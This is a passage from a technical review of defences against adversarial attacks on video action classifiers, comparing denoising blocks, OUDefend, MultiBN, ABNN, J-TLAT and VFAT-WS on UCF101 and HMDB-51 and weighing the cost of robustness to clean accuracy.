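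A systematic difference in training is more plausible. The same settings may have suited the plain network better than the networks with blocks, and such settings can greatly affect accuracy under attack. Kinfu and Vidal trained a 3D ResNeXt-101 on PGD attacks with ε = 8. Halving the step size of the training attack raised accuracy under a separate test attack with ε = 4 from 20.5 to 40.0 percent. The networks with denoising blocks were only 2.5 to 3.8 points less accurate than the plain network under L-infinity PGD.

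The loss seems more likely to come from poor integration of the new blocks into a pretrained network than from a basic mismatch between denoising and video. Poor integration explains why the loss appeared without attacks and hardly depended on the range of the averaging. But this explanation relies on assumptions about pretraining and starting weights that the published description doesn't confirm.

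### Does averaging over time help?

The experiment can't establish how much it matters whether a block averages over time, partly because the two versions may differ in other ways. The small gap between them might suggest that it matters little.

As the previous section noted, both versions should have the same number of parameters, but Lo and colleagues list 1.1 million more for the frame-by-frame version. Its blocks added about 2.6 times as many parameters as the 3D blocks. That would equal about five full-width 1×1 convolutions per block, compared with the equivalent of two in the 3D version.

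The slides label the versions only as "3D conv" and "2D conv frame-by-frame", which doesn't explain the difference. The extra layers could have helped the frame-by-frame version and hidden an advantage of averaging over time. They could also have made it harder to train, in which case the 3D version's small lead doesn't come from averaging over time.

Clip length also matters because, with 16 frames, the last block is the same operation in both versions. Only three of the four blocks would then differ in the range over which they average.

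The comparison is also limited because Lo and colleagues did not test flickering attacks or single-frame perturbations, against which averaging over time should help most.

### Later tests

A search of the literature up to late 2026 found no other test of denoising or non-local blocks in adversarially trained video classifiers. The closest studies tested either other defences or networks that were not adversarially trained.

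*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several adversarial training methods on UCF101 and HMDB-51, using 3D ResNet-18, a variant of it and a video transformer. The comparison includes OUDefend but not the denoising blocks.

It does show why the five-step results above may be too high. After ordinary PGD training, its 3D ResNet-18 classified 39.78 percent of videos correctly under PGD at ε = 10/255, but only 30.44 percent under AutoAttack. A stronger attack would probably lower the numbers in all three columns of the first table, though perhaps not equally.

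In *Can't Fool Me*, Choudhary, Goyal and Sahu (2021) adversarially trained a video transformer on YouTube-8M, a large video dataset, and added a penalty that regularises its attention over time. Attention is closely related to non-local means. On attacked examples, this network reached 91 percent on a precision-based score, compared with 82 percent for simple extensions of adversarial training from images. This suggests that how a network weights different moments can affect its robustness. However, the penalty changes attention that the transformer already has, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of adding a denoising block to a 3D ResNet.

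The recent benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues tests defences that process the video before classification. It also includes TSM, a network that exchanges features between neighbouring frames, with and without non-local blocks. But its defence results combine all the models, so they don't show whether the blocks made a difference.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would start every network from the same Kinetics-trained 3D ResNet-18 and compare four designs: no blocks, null blocks, frame-by-frame denoising and 3D denoising. The two denoising designs would have the same number of parameters. For each design with blocks, some networks would start with random block weights and others with blocks that initially do nothing. With the plain network, this gives seven configurations.

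Researchers would train each configuration both on unaltered videos and on videos attacked with PGD, repeating each run five times. They would then test every network on unaltered and attacked videos, which would supply the robust networks' missing clean accuracy. The attacks should include AutoAttack, a flickering attack and an adaptive attack on the blocks' averaging weights.

This adds up to 70 training runs, 35 of them adversarial. Wang, Liu and colleagues took 102 minutes to train a 3D ResNet-18 on UCF101 with PGD. At that speed, the adversarial runs would take about 60 hours, plus the extra time for the blocks. A university laboratory could easily run the experiment.

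With a few additional runs, the explanations would predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Image denoising doesn't suit video | Denoising blocks still do harm when they start by doing nothing, while null blocks do not |
| New blocks disturb pretrained weights | Blocks that start by doing nothing cause little loss, while random null blocks cause a large one |
| There are too many blocks for a shallow network | One block causes less loss than four, and a 3D ResNet-50 copes better with four |
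| The feature maps are too small | Results improve with frames of 224 × 224 pixels |
| There is too little training data | Training accuracy stays high while test accuracy falls, and training the blocks on Kinetics first removes the loss |
| The result was chance | The ranking of the designs changes between repeated runs |

UCF101 is too small to settle whether averaging over time helps. At accuracies near 34 percent, about 18,000 test videos would be needed for a one-point difference between two networks to exceed two standard errors. An analysis that also used the networks' agreement on individual videos could need fewer. The Kinetics validation set has about 20,000 videos, which would be enough. Training on Kinetics would take much longer, but researchers could train only the two denoising designs and the plain network.

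## What has been designed for video instead?

Researchers have also proposed defences specifically for video networks. The most widely tested is OUDefend, which Lo and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their denoising experiment. Other defences change how a network normalises its features or divide the work among several smaller networks.

Few of these defences make much use of time. In the tutorial *Adversarial Attacks & Defenses in Video*, Lo reserves the term "video-specific" for defences that use properties unique to video, mostly temporal information, and doesn't count OUDefend among them. AdvIT does qualify. It predicts each frame from its neighbours and checks whether the network gives similar outputs for the predicted and real frames. It only detects attacks, and an attacker can evade it by keeping the frames consistent with each other. In *Correction-based Defense Against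 Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, Song, Cong and colleagues (2024) tested AdvIT against five attacks, and it flagged 9 to 31 percent of the attacked videos, depending on the attack, network and dataset.

### How OUDefend works

Networks that clean images usually shrink the picture and then enlarge it again, which brings in context from a wide area but loses local detail. The shrunken representation is called undercomplete because it has fewer values than the input. OUDefend adds a second branch that enlarges the picture first and then shrinks it. The enlarged representation is called overcomplete because it has more values than the input.

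The block processes a feature map in five steps:

1. A 1×1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels, which saves computation in both branches.
2. The overcomplete branch applies three 3×3×3 convolutions and enlarges the map after each one by interpolation. Three more convolutions follow, each with a max-pooling layer that shrinks the map again by keeping only the largest value in each small group. Skip connections carry features from the enlarging half to the shrinking half, and a 1×1×1 convolution in each connection learns which features to pass on.
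3. The undercomplete branch has only two layers. It shrinks the map and then enlarges it.
4. A 1×1×1 convolution adjusts the strength of the undercomplete branch's output before the block fuses the two results. Another one restores the original number of channels.
5. A final 1×1×1 convolution processes the result, and the block adds it to its original input.

Enlarging the map keeps the calculations local. If each enlargement doubles the height and width, a kernel three positions wide spans only 1.5 original positions after the first one. Counting only the convolutions, a value three layers into the overcomplete branch depends on a patch 4.5 original positions wide. The patch would be 7 positions wide if the map kept its size, and 15 if it halved after each layer.

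Lo and colleagues put one block after conv4, the third of the network's four stages, where a 112 × 112 frame has become a 7 × 7 grid. Neighbouring grid positions are 16 pixels apart in the original frame, so the branch preserves only coarse detail.

OUDefend's last step is the same as a denoising block's, but OUDefend learns its whole operation during adversarial training, whereas non-local means follows a fixed rule. Its 3D convolutions can also combine neighbouring time steps. Lo and colleagues didn't test a frame-by-frame version, so it isn't known whether combining time steps helps.

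### OUDefend's original results

Lo and colleagues tested OUDefend in the same way as the denoising blocks, with a separate network trained and tested on each attack.

| Training and test data | Adversarial training alone | With OUDefend | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered videos (ordinary training) | 76.90% | 77.90% | 1.00 |
| L-infinity PGD | 33.94% | 34.18% | 0.24 |
| L2 PGD | 35.05% | 35.32% | 0.27 |
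| MultAV | 47.00% | 47.63% | 0.63 |
| Rectangular occlusion | 41.29% | 42.00% | 0.71 |
| Adversarial framing | 74.81% | 81.76% | 6.95 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 55.99% | 56.25% | 0.26 |
| Average over the six attacks | 48.01% | 49.52% | 1.51 |

OUDefend had the highest score in every row and avoided the losses that came with the denoising blocks. But most of its 1.51-point advantage over adversarial training comes from the framing attack, which contributes 1.16 points. The other five attacks together contribute 0.35. Under L-infinity PGD, OUDefend classified nine more videos correctly out of 3,783. Only the framing gain is larger than the sampling error.

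The conference slides by Lo and colleagues misprint the framing score for adversarial training, and they also list a framing score of 56.25 percent for OUDefend, which differs from the paper's. With both scores from the slides, OUDefend's average gain would be only about 0.4 points. But the slides' average for OUDefend, 49.52 percent, is again consistent with the framing score in the paper. High accuracy under framing is also plausible, because the 3D ResNeXt-101 that Lo and Patel trained against framing reached 80.5 percent.

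Even so, the 81.76 percent is surprising, because OUDefend was more accurate with an adversarial border covering a third of each frame than the ordinarily trained version was on intact videos. OUDefend may have learned to ignore the border, as the network without blocks may have done, but five attack steps may also have been too few to find the most damaging borders.

Lo and colleagues show feature maps in which an undefended network responds strongly to the adversarial border, while one with OUDefend barely does. But the undefended network had no adversarial training, so the maps don't separate the effect of the OUDefend block from that of the training. They also placed the block after the first stage for these maps, rather than the third.

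To test the overcomplete branch, the block was also run with only the undercomplete one. This version reached 33.15 percent accuracy under L-infinity PGD, about 1 point lower than the full block and 0.8 points lower than the network with no block. Both differences are within the sampling error. The version also has far fewer layers than the full block, so even a clear difference between the two could have been due to size.

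### Later tests of OUDefend

In their 2025 comparison of adversarial training methods, Wang and colleagues report results for OUDefend on three backbones: 3D ResNet-18, the Video Swin Transformer, and a pre-activation version of 3D ResNet-18, which normalises features before each convolution instead of after it. They trained the networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at ε = 10/255.

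| Dataset | Backbone | PGD training | OUDefend | Training time in minutes (PGD / OUDefend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 3D ResNet-18 | 30.44% | 30.99% | 102 / 229 |
| UCF101 | 3D pre-activation ResNet-18 | 24.29% | 25.16% | 99 / 236 |
| UCF101 | Video Swin Transformer | 27.14% | 23.74% | 372 / 518 |
| HMDB-51 | 3D ResNet-18 | 11.81% | 13.43% | 61 / 137 |
| HMDB-51 | 3D pre-activation ResNet-18 | 11.59% | 8.19% | 59 / 138 |
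| HMDB-51 | Video Swin Transformer | 11.81% | 14.54% | 220 / 316 |

OUDefend did better in four of the six cases, but its two losses were larger than any of its gains, and on average it was 0.2 points worse. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 910 for UCF101 and 1,355 for HMDB-51. With test sets of those sizes, none of the UCF101 differences exceeds two standard errors. On HMDB-51, the 3.4-point loss clearly exceeds two standard errors, and the 2.7-point gain barely does.

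The block may simply have made some training runs go better and others worse. In five of the six cases, accuracy on unaltered videos changed in the same direction as accuracy under AutoAttack. For example, with 3D ResNet-18 on HMDB-51, accuracy on unaltered videos rose from 15.72 to 20.81 percent.

Wang and colleagues also tested nine other attacks, and adding OUDefend raised average accuracy in only two of the six cases. Under framing, the attack on which OUDefend had originally shown its largest gain, it lowered accuracy in four of the six. On UCF101 with 3D ResNet-18, for example, accuracy under framing was 17.80 percent with OUDefend and 24.40 percent without it. These results suggest that the block gives no general protection against adversarial borders. They don't contradict the original result, because Lo and colleagues trained their networks on framing, whereas Wang and colleagues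 trained theirs only on PGD.

OUDefend looked much worse in the study by Song and colleagues, who tested it on the older networks C3D and I3D. They computed attacked videos in advance and counted how often each defence restored the right label. OUDefend restored it less often than adversarial training did in 19 of 20 comparisons. On unaltered UCF101 videos, I3D's accuracy was 55.3 percent with OUDefend and 87.3 percent with adversarial training.

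But this may not be a fair test of OUDefend. Lo and colleagues designed it to train together with the classifier on attacked videos, while Song and colleagues list it as a defence that needs neither adversarial examples nor retraining of the classifier. If Song and colleagues left out that training, they did not test OUDefend as it was designed.

OUDefend adds only 0.6 million parameters to 3D ResNet-18, or 1.8 percent of the total, and Lo and colleagues call it lightweight. But Song and colleagues found that it made classification take 1.8 to 2.9 times as long. The parameter count is a poor guide to computation here because the block reuses its few weights at every position of an enlarged map, and doubling the height and width three times gives 64 times as many positions.

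### Separate normalisation for different attacks

Adversarial training usually protects a network only against attacks similar to those it trained on. Training on several attacks at once seems an obvious solution, but it can interfere with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of a feature map:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. During training, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch. Afterwards, it uses averages collected during training.

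Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 on clean videos and 4 on attacked ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. An even mixture has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. Normalising with these values puts typical clean features at −0.9 and typical attacked features at +0.9, so the next layer has to process inputs centred on two different values. Separate statistics would centre both on 0.

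MultiBN, the defence Lo and Patel proposed in their study of multiple attacks, keeps separate normalisation statistics for different types of input. Each normalisation layer has one branch for clean videos, one for small or sparse pixel changes and one for physically realisable attacks, such as stickers. All other weights are shared. Lo and Patel trained the second branch on PGD and the third on rectangular occlusion. They left salt-and-pepper noise and framing out of training so that they could test the network on unfamiliar attacks.

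The network also has to decide which branch to use. A separate 3D ResNet-18, the selector, classifies the video as clean or as one of the two types of attack. Simply taking its top choice would block the gradients needed for training, so MultiBN blends the branches with weights from a function called Gumbel-softmax:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_k + G_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + G_j)/\tau\big)}, \qquad \hat z = \sum_k \rho_k z_k.$$

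The selector's score for type k is $\pi_k$, the output of the branch for that type is $z_k$, and $G_k$ is a random number. A lower temperature τ makes the result closer to an all-or-nothing choice. The training loss penalises mistakes in recognising both the action and the type of attack.

The table shows results for a 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF101. The last column gives the share of videos that a network classified correctly in all five versions, one clean and four attacked.

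| Training | Clean | PGD | Occlusion | Framing | Salt-and-pepper | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% | 0.3% |
| Occlusion only | 82.6% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| Clean, PGD and occlusion, ordinary normalisation | 68.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 49.6% | 17.3% |
| The same data, MultiBN | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 34.8% |
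| MultiBN, correct branch chosen by hand | 83.7% | 46.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 40.7% |

Compared with ordinary training on the same mixture, MultiBN doubled the share of videos classified correctly in all five versions and did better in every column. These gains are far larger than OUDefend's. Networks that specialised in one attack still did better than MultiBN against that attack, by 4.4 points for PGD and 10.4 for occlusion.

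The last row is an ideal case, because nobody could choose the branch by hand in practice. Automatic selection lowered clean accuracy by 9.5 points and accuracy under framing by 12.7, so a better selector could improve both substantially. The selector also makes the defence larger than the extra normalisation branches alone would, since a 3D ResNet-18 has about 33 million parameters.

On the smaller HMDB-51 dataset, MultiBN classified 5.0 percent of videos correctly in all five versions, compared with 1.4 percent for the best of the other methods and zero for a network without any defence.

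The selector gives attackers another target. Lo and Patel tried an adaptive attack meant to mislead the selector and the classifier together, but it was weaker than the ordinary attack. They also confirmed that accuracy fell with more steps and larger budgets, and reached zero with an unlimited budget. These checks are useful, but most of their attacks used only five steps, and they tested each type of attack separately. An attacker could combine a rectangle with faint noise over the rest of the frame, and no branch specialises in that combination.

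Nothing in MultiBN depends on time, and Lo and Patel leave temporal information to future work. They found that MultiBN also helped on the small images of CIFAR-10. *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar defence for images, with separate branches for attacks limited by different norms. This defence has a small selector at each normalisation layer, whereas MultiBN has one for the whole network.

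### Normalisation without adversarial training

*Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness* describes ABNN, a defence that trains only on clean data. It uses normalisation statistics from a second network that the attack may disturb less.

For video, this second network is a 3D ResNet-18 pretrained on Kinetics-400, whose weights stay fixed. Every clip passes through both networks. At several depths, ABNN normalises the classifier's features $z_t$ and then gives them the mean and standard deviation of the second network's features $z_s$:

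$$z_t' = \gamma_s\left[\sigma(z_s)\,\frac{z_t-\mu(z_t)}{\sigma(z_t)} + \mu(z_s)\right] + \beta_s.$$

A small learned layer computes $\gamma_s$ and $\beta_s$ from $z_s$. If an attack shifts a whole channel of the classifier's features upward, this step removes the shift, provided the second network's statistics remain close to normal.

ABNN's tests included UCF101 videos and CIFAR-10 images. The video classifier was a 3D ResNeXt-101, and the defences compared with ABNN included a version of OUDefend trained on PGD.

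| Defence | Clean | PGD, ε = 1/255 | Occlusion | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 2 |
| OUDefend | 62.0% | 58.6% | 13.6% | 24 |
| ABNN | 68.3% | 43.4% | 24.4% | 3 |

The compute figures are estimates that count each forward or backward pass through a network as 1. The OUDefend estimate is based on the assumption that its block takes as much computation as the classifier. This roughly fits the times Wang and colleagues measured on the ResNets, where OUDefend slightly more than doubled adversarial training time.

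ABNN takes much less compute to train than OUDefend and did better under occlusion, which neither network was trained on. However, OUDefend was still 15 points better under PGD, with a budget only a quarter of the one in Lo and colleagues' tests. ABNN also lost nearly 25 points of clean accuracy.

ABNN's protection relies on the second network being hard to disturb. The attacker could compute gradients through both networks, but took only five steps and tried only to change the final label. In a stronger test, the attacker would also try to distort the second network's statistics. On images, plain adversarial training reached 51.6 percent accuracy under PGD, while ABNN reached 31.5 percent. The paper doesn't make this comparison for video.

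### A defence for mixtures of experts

The most recent of these defences is for a different kind of classifier. A mixture of experts contains several networks, called experts, and a small router that decides how much each one contributes to the result:

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

$E_i(x)$ is the list of class scores from expert i, and $w_i(x)$ is the weight from the router. In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied mixtures of four 3D ResNet-18 experts in which the router picks one expert for each clip. Only that expert runs, so classification takes 62 percent less computation than in the dense network used for comparison.

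This design gives an attacker two targets. The chosen expert can misclassify a perturbed clip, as any other network can. The router can also send the clip to an expert that handles it badly. Wang and colleagues suspected that the expert with the lowest router score would usually be the easiest to fool, so they designed an attack that steers clips towards it.

On a mixture with ordinary adversarial training, plain PGD against the router alone at ε = 8/255 reduced accuracy only from 49.78 to 42.20 percent. The steering attack reduced it to 18.13 percent, and a joint attack, which misled the router while raising the whole model's loss, reduced it to 4.95 percent. Plain PGD on the whole model left accuracy at 22.09 percent, so an evaluation with PGD alone would have made the mixture look far more robust than it was.

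These stronger attacks also try to increase the model's sensitivity to small changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest K for which

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\| \le K\,\|\delta\|$$

holds for every input and perturbation. It limits how far the output can move when the input moves by a given distance. Nobody can easily compute it for a deep network, so Wang and colleagues estimate it around one clip:

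$$L_{\mathrm{Lip}} = \left(\frac{\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)^2.$$

If a perturbation of length 2 moves the class scores by a distance of 6, the ratio is 3 and $L_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ is 9. The attacks search for perturbations that make this value large, and training then adjusts the weights to make it small. The attacks also adapt the step size to each frame, taking smaller steps where large gradients have accumulated, which is the part of the method that explicitly uses time.

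The defence, called J-TLAT (joint temporal Lipschitz adversarial training), has three steps in every pass through the training data:

1. It trains the router to make the same choice for a clip before and after an attack.
2. It attacks the router to find the two experts that it now favours, and trains those experts on attacked clips.
3. It trains the whole model on attacks against the whole model.

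All three steps include the Lipschitz penalty. A simpler version, TLAT, uses only the third step. The table shows results on UCF101 at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, dense network | 54.51% | 24.84% | 23.30% | |
| Adversarial training, mixture | 49.23% | 19.23% | 21.43% | 6.15% |
| OUDefend, mixture | 51.67% | 15.16% | 18.13% | 2.64% |
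| TLAT, mixture | 51.65% | 30.22% | 22.64% | 9.78% |
| J-TLAT, mixture | 54.29% | 36.37% | 34.29% | 33.96% |

J-TLAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 12.9 points over ordinary adversarial training of the mixture and by 11.0 points over the dense network. The percentages again suggest a test set of 910 videos, and both gains are well beyond the sampling error for a set of that size. TLAT gained 11.0 points under PGD but only 1.2 under AutoAttack, so training the router and experts separately appears essential.

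Wang and colleagues also report that J-TLAT reduced the estimated Lipschitz constant under the joint attack from 596 to 2.3. This is weaker evidence than the accuracies, because dividing all class scores by 100 would reduce the constant a hundredfold without changing any predicted label.

Some of the AutoAttack accuracies may be too high. AutoAttack should be a stronger test than PGD, but it lowered accuracy less for the mixtures with ordinary adversarial training and with OUDefend, so it may not have worked properly against those models. J-TLAT's scores don't show this problem, but its most demanding test was the joint attack, which Wang and colleagues designed together with the defence. A newer attack aimed at J-TLAT could lower its accuracy.

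OUDefend came last under all three attacks in the table. Under AutoAttack, it was 3.3 points below ordinary adversarial training of the mixture, or about 1.8 standard errors, so the gap could be due to chance. It also needed almost eleven times as much computation to classify a clip.

Lo and colleagues tested OUDefend against white-box attacks that used gradients from the defended network itself, so Wang and colleagues are mistaken when they write in their 2025 paper that its evaluation was limited to black-box settings. They probably confused it with an earlier defence that rebuilds attacked frames from neighbouring ones. Lo and colleagues had criticised that defence for having only black-box tests, and Wang and colleagues repeat the criticism just before describing OUDefend.

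J-TLAT improves on adversarial training under AutoAttack more than any other defence in this section, but only its designers appear to have tested it. The 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues covers ten defences, but not J-TLAT, OUDefend or MultiBN.

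## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost in video?

Adversarial training usually makes a video classifier worse at recognising unaltered videos. In published results on UCF101, training on PGD attacks lowered clean accuracy by about 9 to 63 percentage points, although the runs with the largest drops also produced little robustness. Researchers disagree about whether better training could eliminate the loss.

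### Why a trade-off might arise

Ordinary networks may get part of their accuracy from features that predict the label well but are easy to change. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this can force a trade-off in a simple artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees one strong feature and d weak ones:

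$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

The strong feature alone gives 95 percent accuracy. Each weak feature is nearly useless on its own, because its mean is only η away from zero and its standard deviation is 1. But with η = 0.03, the average of d = 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03, making the sign wrong 99.9 percent of the time. The same change barely affects the strong feature.

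Suppose a classifier has 99 percent clean accuracy on this task. In 5 percent of clean examples, the strong feature is wrong and the weak features contradict it. The classifier can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases, because its total error is 1 percent. An attack that makes the weak features point to the wrong class creates the same contradiction in the 95 percent of examples where the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, which limits its robust accuracy to 19 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95 percent with or without the attack. More training data wouldn't remove this trade-off, because it is part of the task.

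In other tasks, a shortage of data could be the problem. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes an artificial task in which the best possible classifier is both accurate and robust, but adversarial training can need more examples than ordinary training to reach high clean accuracy. However, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) presents a theoretical analysis in which additional data can widen the difference between robust and ordinary models.

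These are all mathematical results about simplified tasks, whereas the evidence for real networks is empirical. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they trained on only a few images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it when they used the full training sets.

Network size and overfitting also seem to matter. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in the network's output under attack. On handwritten digits, its strongest setting reduced a small network's clean accuracy from 99.20 to 97.54 percent, but a larger network lost no accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary adversarial training classified 99.8 percent of its training images correctly but only 83.5 percent of the test images. Under attack, the figures were about 93 and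 44 percent, so much of the robustness it had learned on the training images didn't carry over to new ones.

Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in real images. In CIFAR-10, any two images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a typical attack budget is 0.031. If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate, even under perturbations of size r, because a perturbed image is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other.

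This theorem shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not that a network can learn it. The classifier would need the distance to every possible image of a class, and training supplies only some examples. For video, the condition is probably even easier to meet, because the L-infinity distance between two clips is the largest difference among about 600,000 values. But meeting the condition is little evidence that a network can learn such a classifier from the 9,537 training videos in UCF101.

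Their experiments with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, are more direct evidence. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85 to 94.10 percent, compared with 96.66 percent for an ordinary network. It also raised accuracy under PGD from 54.37 to 62.41 percent. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose only from 85.55 to 86.43 percent, compared with 93.87 percent for an ordinary network. Dropout therefore removed about half of the loss in clean accuracy on the house numbers and about a tenth on CIFAR-10.

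### The cost on UCF101

Kinfu and Vidal provide the most detailed measurements for video. They pretrained a 3D ResNeXt-101 on Kinetics-700, a larger version of Kinetics with more than 650,000 videos, and fine-tuned it on UCF101. They then varied the budget and step size of the PGD attack used in training. The last three rows of the table show methods that change the budget during training.

| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 4 | PGD, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 12 |
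|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 2.65% | 2.38% | 2.11% |
| ε = 8, most damaging step (about 1.8) | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| ε = 8, half that step | 72.9% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| ε = 8, step of 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% |
| ε = 4, step of 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% |
| ε = 12, step of 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% |
| Adaptive budget | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% |
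| Budget falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.61% |
| Budget rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% |

Training with the most damaging step size produced a poor classifier, although in theory it should be the best choice because adversarial training is meant to use the worst perturbation within the budget. Clean accuracy fell by 63.5 points, and accuracy at ε = 8 was lower than with either of the other step sizes. The attacks were probably too strong for the network to learn the actions properly, since it did worse on both measures rather than trading one for the other.

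Both weaker attacks worked better. Halving the step preserved more clean accuracy. A step of 8 gave more robustness at ε = 8, even though it is too coarse to find the worst perturbation because it moves a value from its original level to the edge of the budget at once.

### Changing the budget during training

Adaptive adversarial training draws a budget for each batch from the set 0, 2, 4, …, 12. The probability of drawing a budget is its share of the network's total loss:

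$$P(\epsilon_i) = \frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j},$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on training clips attacked with budget $\epsilon_i$. If there were only three budgets, with losses of 1, 3 and 4, the probabilities would be 12.5, 37.5 and 50 percent. Training therefore concentrates on the budgets that currently cause the most trouble. Kinfu and Vidal recalculated the probabilities every ten passes through the data.

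Curriculum adversarial training raises the attack budget on a fixed schedule, so the network first learns the actions from clean or lightly attacked clips and trains on strong attacks later. Reversing the schedule lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points, even though the network then finished on its weakest attacks. Starting with strong attacks seems to have done damage that the later, easier training didn't repair.

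The ordinary network has the highest clean accuracy but very low accuracy at ε = 8. Among the best of the other networks, accuracy at ε = 8 rises from 19.5 percent to 19.9, 23.3 and 29.2 percent as clean accuracy falls from 72.9 percent to 70.1, 64.1 and 61.1 percent. The last of these is the rising-budget network, which beats the remaining four networks on both measures.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If a share q of videos is attacked at ε = 8, the ordinary network classifies $92.3(1-q) + 2.38q$ percent correctly and the rising-budget network $61.1(1-q) + 29.2q$ percent. The rising-budget network is more accurate only if q exceeds 54 percent, or 44 percent at ε = 4. Few systems face attacks that often, and Yang and colleagues note that designers may give up on robustness for this reason. The calculation changes if some mistakes matter more than others,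 as when an attacker tries to get a violent video past a filter.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the type of attack. Kinfu and Vidal trained another adaptive network on attacks limited to salient frames, a patch or the border. Its clean accuracy was 92.6 percent, compared with 93.0 percent for the ordinary network. Accuracy under border attacks rose from 0 to 80.2 percent. They used only 100 test videos, so the true loss could be several points, but it is clearly far below 30. Such attacks leave much of the video intact, and a network can learn to rely on that part. Similarly, Lo and Patel found that training on rectangular occlusion reduced clean accuracy less than training on PGD did.

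### VFAT-WS

Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced VFAT-WS (video fast adversarial training with weak-to-strong consistency), which aims to reduce both the loss of clean accuracy and the training time. It replaces the usual multi-step attack with a single PGD step from a random starting point. Single-step training is fast but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes robust to the one-step attack used in training but remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

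To prevent this, VFAT-WS alters each clip before attacking it. Wang and colleagues argue that adversarial noise is mostly in fine detail, while the content of a video is mostly in its coarse shapes. A Gaussian blur separates the two. The method then shifts the fine detail by N frames and adds it back to the blurred video:

$$X_P = \mathrm{Shift}(X_{HF}, N) + X_{LF}.$$

Here $X_{LF}$ is the blurred video and $X_{HF}$ is the detail that the blur removes. Suppose a pixel has a blurred value of 100 and detail of +5 in frame 1, and a blurred value of 120 and detail of −3 in frame 7. With N = 6, frame 7 takes its detail from frame 1, so the pixel's value there changes from 117 to 125. The action is still recognisable, but the detail no longer matches the frame it appears in, so it is less useful to the network. In the terms used by Tsipras and colleagues, the method makes a fragile feature less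 predictive during training.

Each clip gets a weak and a strong alteration. The weak one only shifts the detail. The strong one uses more blur and a larger shift, and also mixes in detail from other videos. The network then trains on a combination of three losses:

$$L = 0.8\,(L_{\text{weak}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{strong}}) + 0.2\,L_{\text{label}}.$$

The two consistency losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. $L_{\text{weak}}$ compares the network's predictions for the weakly altered clip with and without an attack. $L_{\text{strong}}$ compares its predictions for the attacked, strongly altered clip with those for the unattacked, weakly altered one. A network could make both losses zero by making the same prediction for every video, but the classification loss $L_{\text{label}}$ prevents that. This loss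 is applied to the weakly altered clips both with and without the attack, so the network still learns from unattacked videos.

VFAT-S is a simpler variant that uses the strong alteration without the full weak-to-strong scheme. The table shows results on UCF101 for networks trained at ε = 8/255 and tested with AutoAttack at ε = 10/255.

| Backbone | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
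| 3D ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 51.10% | 2.42% | |
| 3D ResNet-18 | PGD | 42.53% | 30.44% | 102 |
| 3D ResNet-18 | VFAT-S | 45.27% | 34.29% | 24 |
| 3D ResNet-18 | VFAT-WS | 44.51% | 35.71% | 40 |
| Video Swin Transformer | Ordinary | 59.89% | 3.30% | |
| Video Swin Transformer | PGD | 40.22% | 27.14% | 372 |
| Video Swin Transformer | VFAT-S | 63.66% | 33.96% | 72 |
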